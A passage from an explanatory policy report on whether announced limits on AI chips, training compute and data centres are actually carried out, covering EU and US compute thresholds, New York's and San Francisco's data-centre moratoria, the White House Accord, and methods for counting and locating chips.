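# Whether announced restrictions on AI compute and data centres are carried out

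## What can be restricted, and how a restriction can fail

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, which use large amounts of electricity. Chips and buildings are easier to count than software or ideas, so compute is an obvious target for anyone who wants to slow AI down or keep it from a rival country. Local authorities also have reasons to limit data centres, which compete with other users for land and power. Governments have banned chip exports and paused data-centre construction, grid operators have held back connections, and some AI companies have temporarily halted their own training.

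In this report, a restriction is any announced limit on AI chips, on the computing done with them, or on the buildings and power that serve them. Such announcements do not always lead to less computing. A pause may start late, a ban may leave out most of the chips it seemed to cover, and a developer blocked in one county may build in the next.

### What AI computing consists of

The basic unit is the AI chip, a processor that does very many multiplications at once. NVIDIA's H100 is the common yardstick. NVIDIA lists its maximum power draw as 700 watts and offers it in servers of four or eight chips. Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert a mixed stock of hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its performance.

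A data centre supplies its servers with power, cooling and network links. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW). That is about one kilowatt per chip, of which the chip itself uses up to 700 watts and the equipment around it uses the rest. The electricity comes from the public grid, which requires a connection from a utility or grid operator, or from on-site generators such as gas turbines.

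The chips are used for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, by running it over huge amounts of data. Inference means running the finished model for its users. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that the largest clusters are mainly used for training, while operators can spread inference over smaller sites in many places. A limit on very large sites therefore restricts the training of new models more than the use of existing ones.

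Cloud companies rent out computing power by the hour, and the customer may be on another continent. Remote access means renting computing power on chips in another country without owning or importing them. It matters for every rule that regulates the sale or shipment of hardware, because renting involves neither.

### Four kinds of restriction, and who can impose them

Restrictions on facilities come from the bodies whose approval a builder needs. A town or county can refuse a building permit, an environmental agency a permit for generators, and a grid operator a connection. A legislature can block all of these approvals at once by statute. A moratorium is a temporary stop on permits, grid connections or construction for a whole class of facilities. It normally applies to new projects, so existing data centres keep running.

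Restrictions on chips come mostly from national governments, which have authority over the firms that make and sell them. The United States controls exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). Such controls have some chance of working because so few firms can make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. However, chips are small and valuable, and a government that controls the first sale may lose track of later ones. This makes room for diversion, in which restricted chips reach a forbidden user through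 a false or intermediate buyer.

A third kind of restriction limits the amount of computing, wherever it happens. A compute cap is a ceiling on the operations used to train one model, or on the computing power of one site or owner. A legislature could impose a cap at home, or several countries could agree on one by treaty. A cap on training is harder to check than a limit on construction, because a training run can't be seen from the road. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators ask for logs of chip use, records of how hard the chips worked, and hardware specifications, all of which the developer holds.

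Finally, a company can restrict its own training without anyone's permission. It can also resume whenever it chooses, unless a law or contract prevents it, and it decides what counts as the training it has stopped. Outsiders have to take its word unless there is verification, which means checking a claim of compliance through someone other than the restricted party, or by means that party does not control.

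### Five outcomes

A restriction has to be judged against a baseline, which is the capacity and use that existed when the restriction was announced. The possible outcomes below are measured against that baseline. The examples are invented.

| Outcome | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out | The capacity or activity falls, or stops growing, by the amount and for the period announced | A city announces a one-year stop on data-centre permits and issues none for twelve months |
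| Delayed | The limit, or its enforcement, starts later than announced | A ministry announces an export ban for March, and customs officers first stop a shipment in November |
| Narrowed | The limit takes effect, but covers much less than the announcement suggested | A state pauses all new data centres, then lets through every project that had already applied, nine in ten of the total |
| Displaced | The capacity moves to a place, owner or power source outside the rule | A grid operator refuses a 200 MW connection, and the developer installs 200 MW of gas turbines on the site |
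| Replaced by a new arrangement | A fresh deal or licence gives back what the restriction took away | A company closes its training cluster, sells the chips to a partner and rents them back the following week |

Narrowing usually works through exemptions, which are classes of projects, users or uses that the text excludes from the restriction. The last example in the table is also a nominal withdrawal, which is a withdrawal or shutdown that someone announces, and perhaps formally completes, while the capacity or its use continues.

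One case can fall under several of these headings. Suppose a county pauses data centre construction for two years and issues no permits, and the developer puts up the same building across the county line. The county fully carried out its moratorium, but the capacity was displaced. Whether the restriction worked depends on whether its purpose was to spare the county's water and power or to slow the growth of AI. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about compute rules in general. Even perfect proof that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations would not show that the number had anything to do with the danger. Whether a restriction was followed and whether it achieved its purpose need separate evidence, and much of the disagreement about particular restrictions comes from people treating evidence about one as if it settled the other.

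### From chips to FLOP

Grid operators measure restrictions in megawatts, customs officers count chips, and compute caps are set in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Analysts measure training compute in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse. The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second", but the European law counts total operations. The error matters because a speed of 10^25 FLOP per second would take ten billion H100s.

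Erben and colleagues give the formula that links the units:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Data sheets can overstate a chip's peak speed. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page for users of its computing cluster explains that the speed halves without sparsity. That leaves about 989 trillion operations per second, close to the round figure of 10^15 that Erben and colleagues use.

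Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, and a technical handbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), advises engineers to aim for more than 40%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that trained language models on filtered data, reached 56% of peak on its H100s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. A value of 40% is a reasonable middle assumption, but actual runs can fall well above or below it.

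One H100 at 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day, so 10^25 operations take about 289,000 chip-days. A developer can use any combination of chips and days that reaches this total, such as about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, or 10,000 H100s, drawing about 10 MW, for 29 days.

| H100s | Approximate power | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
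|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 289 | 2,890 |
| 2,900 | 2.9 MW | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 | 289 |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 | 29 |

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s, offers a rough check on the chip formula. Erben and colleagues estimate its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP without using any hardware figures. They multiply the number of parameters by the number of pieces of text in the training data, and then by six, because each parameter takes two operations per piece of text to run the model forward and four to work backward and correct it. At 40% utilisation, the chip formula gives 67 days of training for that total, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues describe as normal for leading models.

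The table also shows why some proposals limit a site's computing speed as well as the size of a training run. A developer with fewer chips can train for longer, but only up to a point. Erben and colleagues report a common view that training runs are unlikely ever to last more than a year, and in a year 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform only slightly more than 10^25 FLOP.

These conversions are less precise than they look. The 100-day run needs 5,800 chips at 20% utilisation and 1,900 at 60%, and training in an 8-bit format roughly doubles the peak speed again. An inspector who knows only how many chips a site holds and how long they ran can therefore estimate total compute to within a factor of about three. A power meter alone allows only a weaker estimate, while the developer's own records allow a better one. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the hardware method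 and the parameter method differed by at most a factor of two, and they recommend that any rule allow a margin of error.

H100-equivalents have a similar weakness. By peak speed, one of the B300s in the *Beam Model Technical Report* equals about 2.3 H100s. At 21% utilisation, it delivered about 470 trillion operations per second, fewer than the 558 trillion that each H100 delivered in *Deep Ignorance*. The two projects trained different models with different software, so these figures are not a direct comparison of the chips. But a count in H100-equivalents measures what the hardware could do, so actual use can rise or fall while the count stays the same.

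### Caps and reporting thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten separate strict compute thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from regulated ones, above which it requires a licence or monitoring. The strict caps they collected range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP per training run, and all are proposals for international agreements. Neither of the two best-known thresholds that governments have adopted prohibits anything, although news reports often treat any FLOP figure in a law as a limit.

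The first is in the European Union's AI Act. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, in the version consolidated on 27 July 2026. A model with such capabilities is classed as having "systemic risk", and the European Commission can put a model in that class on other grounds too. The provider of a model in this class must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The notice is due within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text. Developers reserve their chips well ahead, so they can learn this before training begins.

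These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them, including through fines, from 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The fines are for neglecting the duties, so a company that fulfils every duty breaks no rule by using ten times the threshold compute to train a model. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

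The American threshold was higher and shorter-lived. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order also directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented their chips to train large models, an early attempt to monitor remote access.

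Under a separate threshold for hardware, owners had to report any cluster in a single data centre whose theoretical maximum speed reached 10^20 operations per second. At the H100's 16-bit speed without sparsity, that means about 100,000 chips and 100 MW. According to Erben and colleagues, no installation reached that size until xAI's Memphis cluster did in July 2024. But the order did not specify a number format. At the fastest speed NVIDIA lists for the chip, for 8-bit numbers with sparsity, the threshold is about 25,000 chips, a quarter as many.

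President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) confirms in a letter to the House of Representatives. The government gave up its claim to be told about larger models, but American developers gained no new freedom to train them, because the order had never limited model size.

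## Reading an announcement: what it commits anyone to do

Data-centre moratoria and company pledges are as easy to misread as FLOP thresholds, so it helps to read the text closely before looking for effects. A reader can find most of the gaps between an announcement and the duties it creates by asking six questions.

| Question | A weak answer | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly stops? | "New data centres" | Nobody knows whether permits, grid connections, building work or operation must cease |
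| Measured from what baseline? | No figure for what existed or was planned | Nobody can work out later what the restriction prevented |
| By what date? | "As soon as practicable", or when a study is ready | The start or the end can slip without anyone breaking a promise |
| With which exemptions? | A size threshold that developers can design around, or a vague excluded use | Most of the capacity may fall outside the rule |
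| Checked by whom? | The restricted party | Outsiders have only its word |
| What happens on breach or expiry? | Nothing in the text | Ignoring the rule costs nothing, or every stalled project resumes the day it ends |

Each weak answer leaves room for delay, narrowing or displacement, but it doesn't prove bad faith. Drafters may leave out a baseline because nobody has measured one, and an emergency measure may come too quickly for anyone to set up an inspection scheme.

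### New York's bill and Executive Order 62

New York's legislature and governor produced two versions of the same restriction within six weeks. On 4 June 2026 the legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would impose a one-year halt on state permits for new data centres with a peak demand of 20 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The bill needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, but on 14 July she signed her own Executive Order 62 instead. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) described the order as "delaying new construction for up to one year".

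New York's order directs only one agency, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), to leave certain applications undecided. It covers applications for discretionary permits, which an agency may refuse after weighing a project's effects, to build or expand a data centre that can use 50 MW or more. *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm Foley & Lardner, points out that towns can still issue zoning approvals and building permits. A project of any size that needs no discretionary permit from DEC can go ahead.

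The order also exempts any application that DEC had found complete before 14 July. A developer who applied in May for a 300 MW site can still get a permit if DEC had marked the file complete by 13 July, but has to wait if a document was missing. A lawyers' comparison of the order and the bill on the legal-news site Mondaq (2026) lists this exemption among the ways the order is softer.

The table below shows how both texts would apply to invented projects. "Proceeds" means only that the state keeps processing the application, which it may still refuse.

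| Invented project | Under the order | Under the bill, if signed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 MW, new application | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| 49 MW, new application | Proceeds | Waits |
| 300 MW, complete before 14 July | Proceeds | Waits, on Mondaq's reading |
| 300 MW, filed in May but incomplete on 14 July | Waits | Waits |
| Two 49 MW buildings on adjoining plots | Waits | Waits |
| Two 49 MW buildings a mile apart | Proceeds | Waits |
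| 300 MW, needing only local approvals | Proceeds | Probably proceeds |

A threshold of 50 MW makes sense for protecting the grid from the very largest customers, but it would do little to limit AI training. A 49 MW data centre could run some 49,000 H100-equivalents, which at 40% utilisation would reach Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in 59 days.

The obvious way to avoid the threshold is to divide a large project into smaller ones, but the order's definition rules out the simplest version of this. It counts "a facility or group of facilities located on the same site or contiguous sites" as one data centre, in the wording Mondaq quotes. Two 49 MW halls on adjoining plots are therefore a single 98 MW data centre, even if different companies own them, because the quoted definition has no ownership test. It also covers facilities that "can consume" 50 MW, so a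 developer can't avoid the threshold by building for 60 MW and promising to use 45. But two halls separated by someone else's land are not on contiguous sites, and one owner could run them together over fast network links. DEC might still treat such a pair as one project, though the definition offers little basis for doing so.

Some uses are exempt at any size. *New York State E.O. 62*, ISOC LIVE's section-by-section summary, lists facilities used primarily for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. The education exemption names Empire AI, the state's AI computing consortium, which Hochul launched. Foley & Lardner describe the research exemption as covering "specified research", but ISOC LIVE's summary gives quantum and biomedical research only as examples. If the summary is right, an AI company could try to present a training cluster as a research facility.

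The order's weakest part is its baseline. It cites nearly 12 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre requests waiting for a grid connection in May 2026, more than 8 GW of which joined the queue in 2025. According to the order, some of this demand may never materialise. Hochul has also spoken of 30 pending applications, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Neither figure shows how much capacity the order held back, which is the capacity that was waiting for a DEC permit with an incomplete file on 14 July.

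Crediting the governor's July order with every stalled project in the grid queue would overstate its effect. WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026) reports that the town of East Fishkill passed its own three-year moratorium in June, which blocked a proposed 1 GW data centre that had appeared in the queue.

The end date is also uncertain. Permits stay on hold until another agency, the Department of Public Service, delivers a final environmental impact statement on the whole industry. The order sets deadlines of 60 days for guidance on community benefits, 90 days for a report on grid studies and twelve months for a report on water use, but Foley & Lardner found no fixed deadline for the impact statement. Mondaq, however, treats 14 July 2027 as the outer limit. ISOC LIVE's summary supports Foley & Lardner's reading, as it describes the hold as lasting until the statement is delivered.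 The pause could also end early. In a press release quoted in Good Good Good's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul establishes the nation's first statewide moratorium*, the governor promised to lift the moratorium once the state had finalised its standards.

Compliance is fairly easy to check at the permit stage, because a breach would mean DEC had issued a permit it should have held back, and that permit would be on record. It is harder to check whether a site declared at 49 MW stays at that level. DEC may require applicants to state in writing whether their project involves a data centre, but ISOC LIVE's summary mentions no inspections after opening and no special penalty for a false statement. Electricity meter readings could show whether a site had exceeded its declared level if someone had the job of comparing them with the application.

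### Why the governor chose the narrower version, and what followed

A member of Hochul's staff said that the bill was complicated and that an order was the fastest way to act while talks with the legislature continued, according to Foley & Lardner. That explains why she used an order and why it leaves out some of the bill's provisions, such as new electricity rates for large data centres and a target of 90% renewable power by 2040. But it doesn't account for the threshold, since she could have signed an order with a 20 MW limit just as quickly.

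Her earlier remarks give a better explanation. WXXI News reports that in May she ruled out a "flat-out moratorium" and said she did not want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry. Two months later she said the scale of the proposed projects had helped change her mind. The higher threshold let her stop the largest projects without ruling out the rest. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her order to the bill, and its president called her position "pretty moderate". Another legal alert on Mondaq suggests that the order may reflect the governor's doubts about whether the concerns are well founded, or about how to regulate.

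Supporters of a stricter rule welcomed the order but still wanted legislation. The environmental law group Earthjustice (2026) asked the state to leave developers no gaps and urged Hochul to sign the bill as well. French (2026) reported in *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules* that lawmakers were still pressing for legislation two weeks after the order.

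By 25 November 2026 Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill and had until the end of the year to decide, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). So far, therefore, only the order has restricted any permits, although the bill is stricter. Signing the bill could affect projects between 20 and 50 MW, and Foley & Lardner warned developers in that range that a compromise might still cover them.

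Hochul also wants data centres to meet new terms after the pause. They would have to supply their own power or pay a premium for electricity, and pay host communities $1 million per megawatt, or $50 million for a 50 MW site. These terms could affect the industry in New York for longer than the pause, because they would apply to every large project that resumes.

WAMC's November report mentions no lawsuit against the order. Developers have gone to court over county moratoria in Texas, North Carolina and California, so a challenge remains possible. But a state order that delays state permits may be harder to challenge than a county ban. The developer in Texas argued that counties generally lack the power to zone land, which would not work against a state agency deciding its own permits.

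### San Francisco: a broad rule for 45 days

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 11–0 on 6 October 2026 for an emergency ordinance that halts all city approvals of data centres, and the mayor signed it on 16 October, according to Legal 500's *Pause Or Playbook?* (2026). The ordinance has no megawatt threshold, so a 1 MW project has to wait in San Francisco while a 49 MW project can proceed in New York.

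There are two exemptions. One covers computing that is accessory to another permitted use of a building, such as a company's server room. The Board reasoned that these rooms differ in size, power demand and purpose from facilities that sell computing to outside customers. The other covers repairs and maintenance that do not increase a data centre's size or capacity. For example, an owner may replace a broken cooling unit, but may not use the replacement to make room for more servers.

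San Francisco also deals with splitting differently. Its definition combines properties that touch or are separated only by a public road, provided they have a common owner or controller. New York's word "contiguous" may not cover properties separated by a road. However, two neighbouring halls with separate owners would count as one data centre in New York and as two in San Francisco. This makes little difference in San Francisco because it has no size threshold, so each hall needs approval anyway.

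The ordinance's 45 days, counted from the mayor's signature, ended on 30 November, and so short a delay barely matters to a project that takes years to plan and build. State law allows extensions of up to 22 months and 15 days, for a total of about two years, so the ordinance's effect depends almost entirely on whether the Board uses them. The Planning Department had to report within 25 days on what the city was doing about the problems behind the moratorium, so the Board at least has to look at the matter again before the time runs out.

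### The White House Accord: "believe" and "should"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control for companies that develop the most capable models. The companies would monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee it all.

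The Accord sets no limit on chips, training compute or data centres, so it is not a restriction in the sense used here, although a headline about companies accepting controls could make it look like one. It also applies only to those who signed. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

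American law sets a demanding test for promises of this kind. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for risks to national security, and it can require the companies involved to sign agreements that reduce those risks. These agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A writer whose team at CFIUS negotiated such agreements applies the test to the Accord in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The Accord's central sentence is that the signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. The writer argues that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The word "will" appears only where the companies undertake to meet regularly and set standards.

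The four criteria separate problems that the word "toothless" runs together:

- **Effective** terms would achieve their purpose if everyone followed them. Good monitoring might catch a dangerous model, but the Accord leaves the commercial reasons for building one untouched. New York's order could protect the grid from new loads of 50 MW and more, though it would do little to slow AI.
- **Verifiable** terms let an outsider establish whether someone has complied. A permit exists or it doesn't, so New York and San Francisco do well here. The Accord has no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.
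- **Monitorable** terms allow checks to continue over time. The Accord's auditors would report to a committee of the company's own board, and its four layers include no duty to publish what they find. In New York, the gap is the declared 49 MW site after it opens.
- **Enforceable** terms have consequences. DEC can withhold a permit that a builder needs. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which leaves the signatories' reputations as the only penalty.

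The criticism of the wording is slightly too harsh, because the Accord also contains a firmer sentence. After describing the controls, the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company that never hired an outside auditor would have broken that commitment. But the sentence sets no deadline, so a company without an auditor can always say it is still looking for one.

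Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the Accord as a significant step because the leaders of every major American lab had committed to internal controls and several layers of audit. He also called it a starting point for standards across the industry. The Accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Voluntary terms have the advantage that companies can adopt them at once, whereas New York's bill was still unsigned more than five months after it passed. Companies can also test audit methods before a legislature writes them into law. An outside evaluator with proper access could also find faults that a company's own staff had missed or preferred not to report.

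This defence is strongest if the companies fill in what the Accord omits. Each signatory could name its auditor, give a starting date and publish the findings without waiting for Congress. Until they do, outsiders can't tell which signatories are carrying out the Accord.

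## Setting a baseline: finding facilities and counting chips

Even an exact figure for a cut means little without a baseline. Suppose a country announces that it has switched off 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is half its capacity if it had 200,000, but only 5% if it had two million. If it declared only some of its chips, the undeclared ones may still be running.

A baseline also needs a date, because the stock grows so fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles public data on AI, estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. If a country's stock grew at that rate, from one million to three million H100-equivalents, the country could then cut it by 20% and truthfully announce a large reduction. It would still have 2.4 million, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

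An inventory normally starts with owners' declarations. An owner who plans to break a rule has a reason to leave some chips out, so a checker compares the declarations with other evidence: sellers' accounts, customs records, building permits, satellite images, electricity records and the testimony of staff. Staff may know of a site that appears in no document, but they risk their jobs by reporting it. In 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report illegal chip exports protection from dismissal and 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean.com's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill then still needed a vote in the House of Representatives.

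### What sales records show

Chip companies do not consistently publish how many chips they sell, so analysts estimate sales from revenue and prices. A hypothetical company that earned $30 billion from a chip would have sold about a million of them at an average price of $30,000, or 1.2 million at $25,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on this kind of evidence, along with companies' own statements about shipments. For most of its estimates, the upper end of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the lower end.

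The database covers five large designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and does not explicitly account for chips that owners have retired. It also counts chips when they are delivered, which can be weeks or months before they are running in a data centre. A baseline taken from sales would therefore include some chips not yet in use, and an owner who promised to stop using a tenth of its chips could count those towards the tenth.

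Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the same stock among its owners, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. In a July 2026 preprint, Koopmanschap and Barten use the results to see how much of the world's stock outsiders can account for. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

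Much less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI also catalogues large AI data centres, which it finds through public sources and confirms with permits, company documents and satellite images. The sites it had identified held about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%. Since Epoch AI looked only for large sites, a wider search could find more.

Koopmanschap and Barten call these 20.2 million "chips", but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The preprint's Chinese figure of 1.12 million is also close to the roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents that a New York Times article, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, reports for Chinese companies at the end of 2025.

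The unit matters because an inspector has to count physical chips. Epoch AI converts 147,645 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips into 46,554 H100-equivalents. At that rate, a million H100-equivalents could be about 3.2 million A100s, or about 430,000 newer chips that each match 2.3 H100s.

Ownership records also don't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them.

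Customs records offer a separate check on location. Epoch AI's newest estimates, summarised in its *AI chips*, combine these records with data on domestic production. They indicate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. China's share in these estimates is about twice the share that the ownership data give to Chinese companies. The difference is not a measure of smuggling, because one estimate goes by location and the other by owner, and they cover different periods.

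### How large a hidden cluster could be

A hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips still unaccounted for, leaving on the order of a million. They treat this figure as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The bound is very high. A million H100-equivalents would draw about 1 GW, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre in September 2024 was a tenth of that size, although the record size has doubled about every seven months since then.

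The figure is also uncertain, because an error of only 5% in the world total would change it by a million H100-equivalents. The calculation also depends on chips traced to a company being where the company says they are. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese totals, and cites an estimate that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024. Somebody else bought those chips first, so the records probably still list them under another owner.

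Someone who wanted to hide a million H100-equivalents would probably spread them over many sites, for example 100 sites of 10,000 or 1,000 sites of 1,000. The size of the smallest site that a search can find therefore matters more than the upper bound.

### What satellites and electricity records can find

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and much of the equipment that removes the heat stands outside or on the roof. In a satellite image, this equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how this equipment changes as sites get smaller.

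| Site, in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | How it sheds heat | Chance of finding it if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers on a very large scale | High |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Still good, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those of a hospital or hotel | Much lower |
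| 100 | 100 kW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Almost none from outside |

Cooling towers shed heat by evaporating water and are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, so a row of tall towers beside such a small building looks unusual. Manufacturers' standard designs for 1 MW sites instead use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that also sit on the roofs of supermarkets and offices. The smallest sites need only packaged air conditioning, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

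Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognising data centres in satellite images, fits this pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Four is a very small number of sites, and the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range.

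Finding every large data centre in a country is also harder than recognising every one in a sample, because a country has so many other buildings. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of a million ordinary buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, though this is probably an undercount.

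Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data centre draws about the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States alone has 137 known mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW. A data centre that draws only 100 kW is hard to tell apart from millions of mid-sized commercial customers. The records are only available if the utility cooperates, and they leave out any site that generates all its own power. They work best in combination with images. Together, the two can identify sites worth visiting, such as a building that looks like a warehouse but draws 10 MW all night.

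Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open-research analysis. Smaller sites may also be detectable, since that analysis shows only that detection is possible at this size, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. The preprint also leaves out legal and political obstacles, such as a government refusing to let inspectors in.

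If the figure is roughly right, the lower compute caps would be hard to enforce. At 40% utilisation, 100 H100s would take 289 days to perform 10^24 operations, the lowest cap on a training run that Koopmanschap and Barten collected. Someone with a single container could therefore break that cap in less than a year, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. A cap of 10^27 is much easier to enforce, because a site with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach it.

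This comparison assumes that each site works alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that improvements in distributed training could let several sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each do one large training run together. A search that found only the biggest buildings would miss these sites.

### Following the chips instead of the buildings

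Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, so a government or treaty body can start counting at the factory. A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report every sale, move and disposal.

Koopmanschap and Barten want each chip's record to begin at fabrication and continue through testing and packaging until the chip is installed in a monitored facility. If that worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach such sites afterwards. But a registry of new chips wouldn't include the history of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had already sold by the end of 2025, so inspectors would have to trace those through declarations and searches.

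Someone also has to check that the registry is accurate. Scher and Thiergart's simplest method is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could start immediately if the owners let the inspectors in.

The inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If 1% of the chips registered at a large site are missing, a random sample of 300 serial numbers has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would need to confirm the identity of each chip they sample. US prosecutors allege that the defendants in one smuggling case used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

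### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove its own location from a distance. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends the result back. The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. The server measures how long the exchange took, and because the signal had to travel both ways, the distance has an upper limit:

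maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

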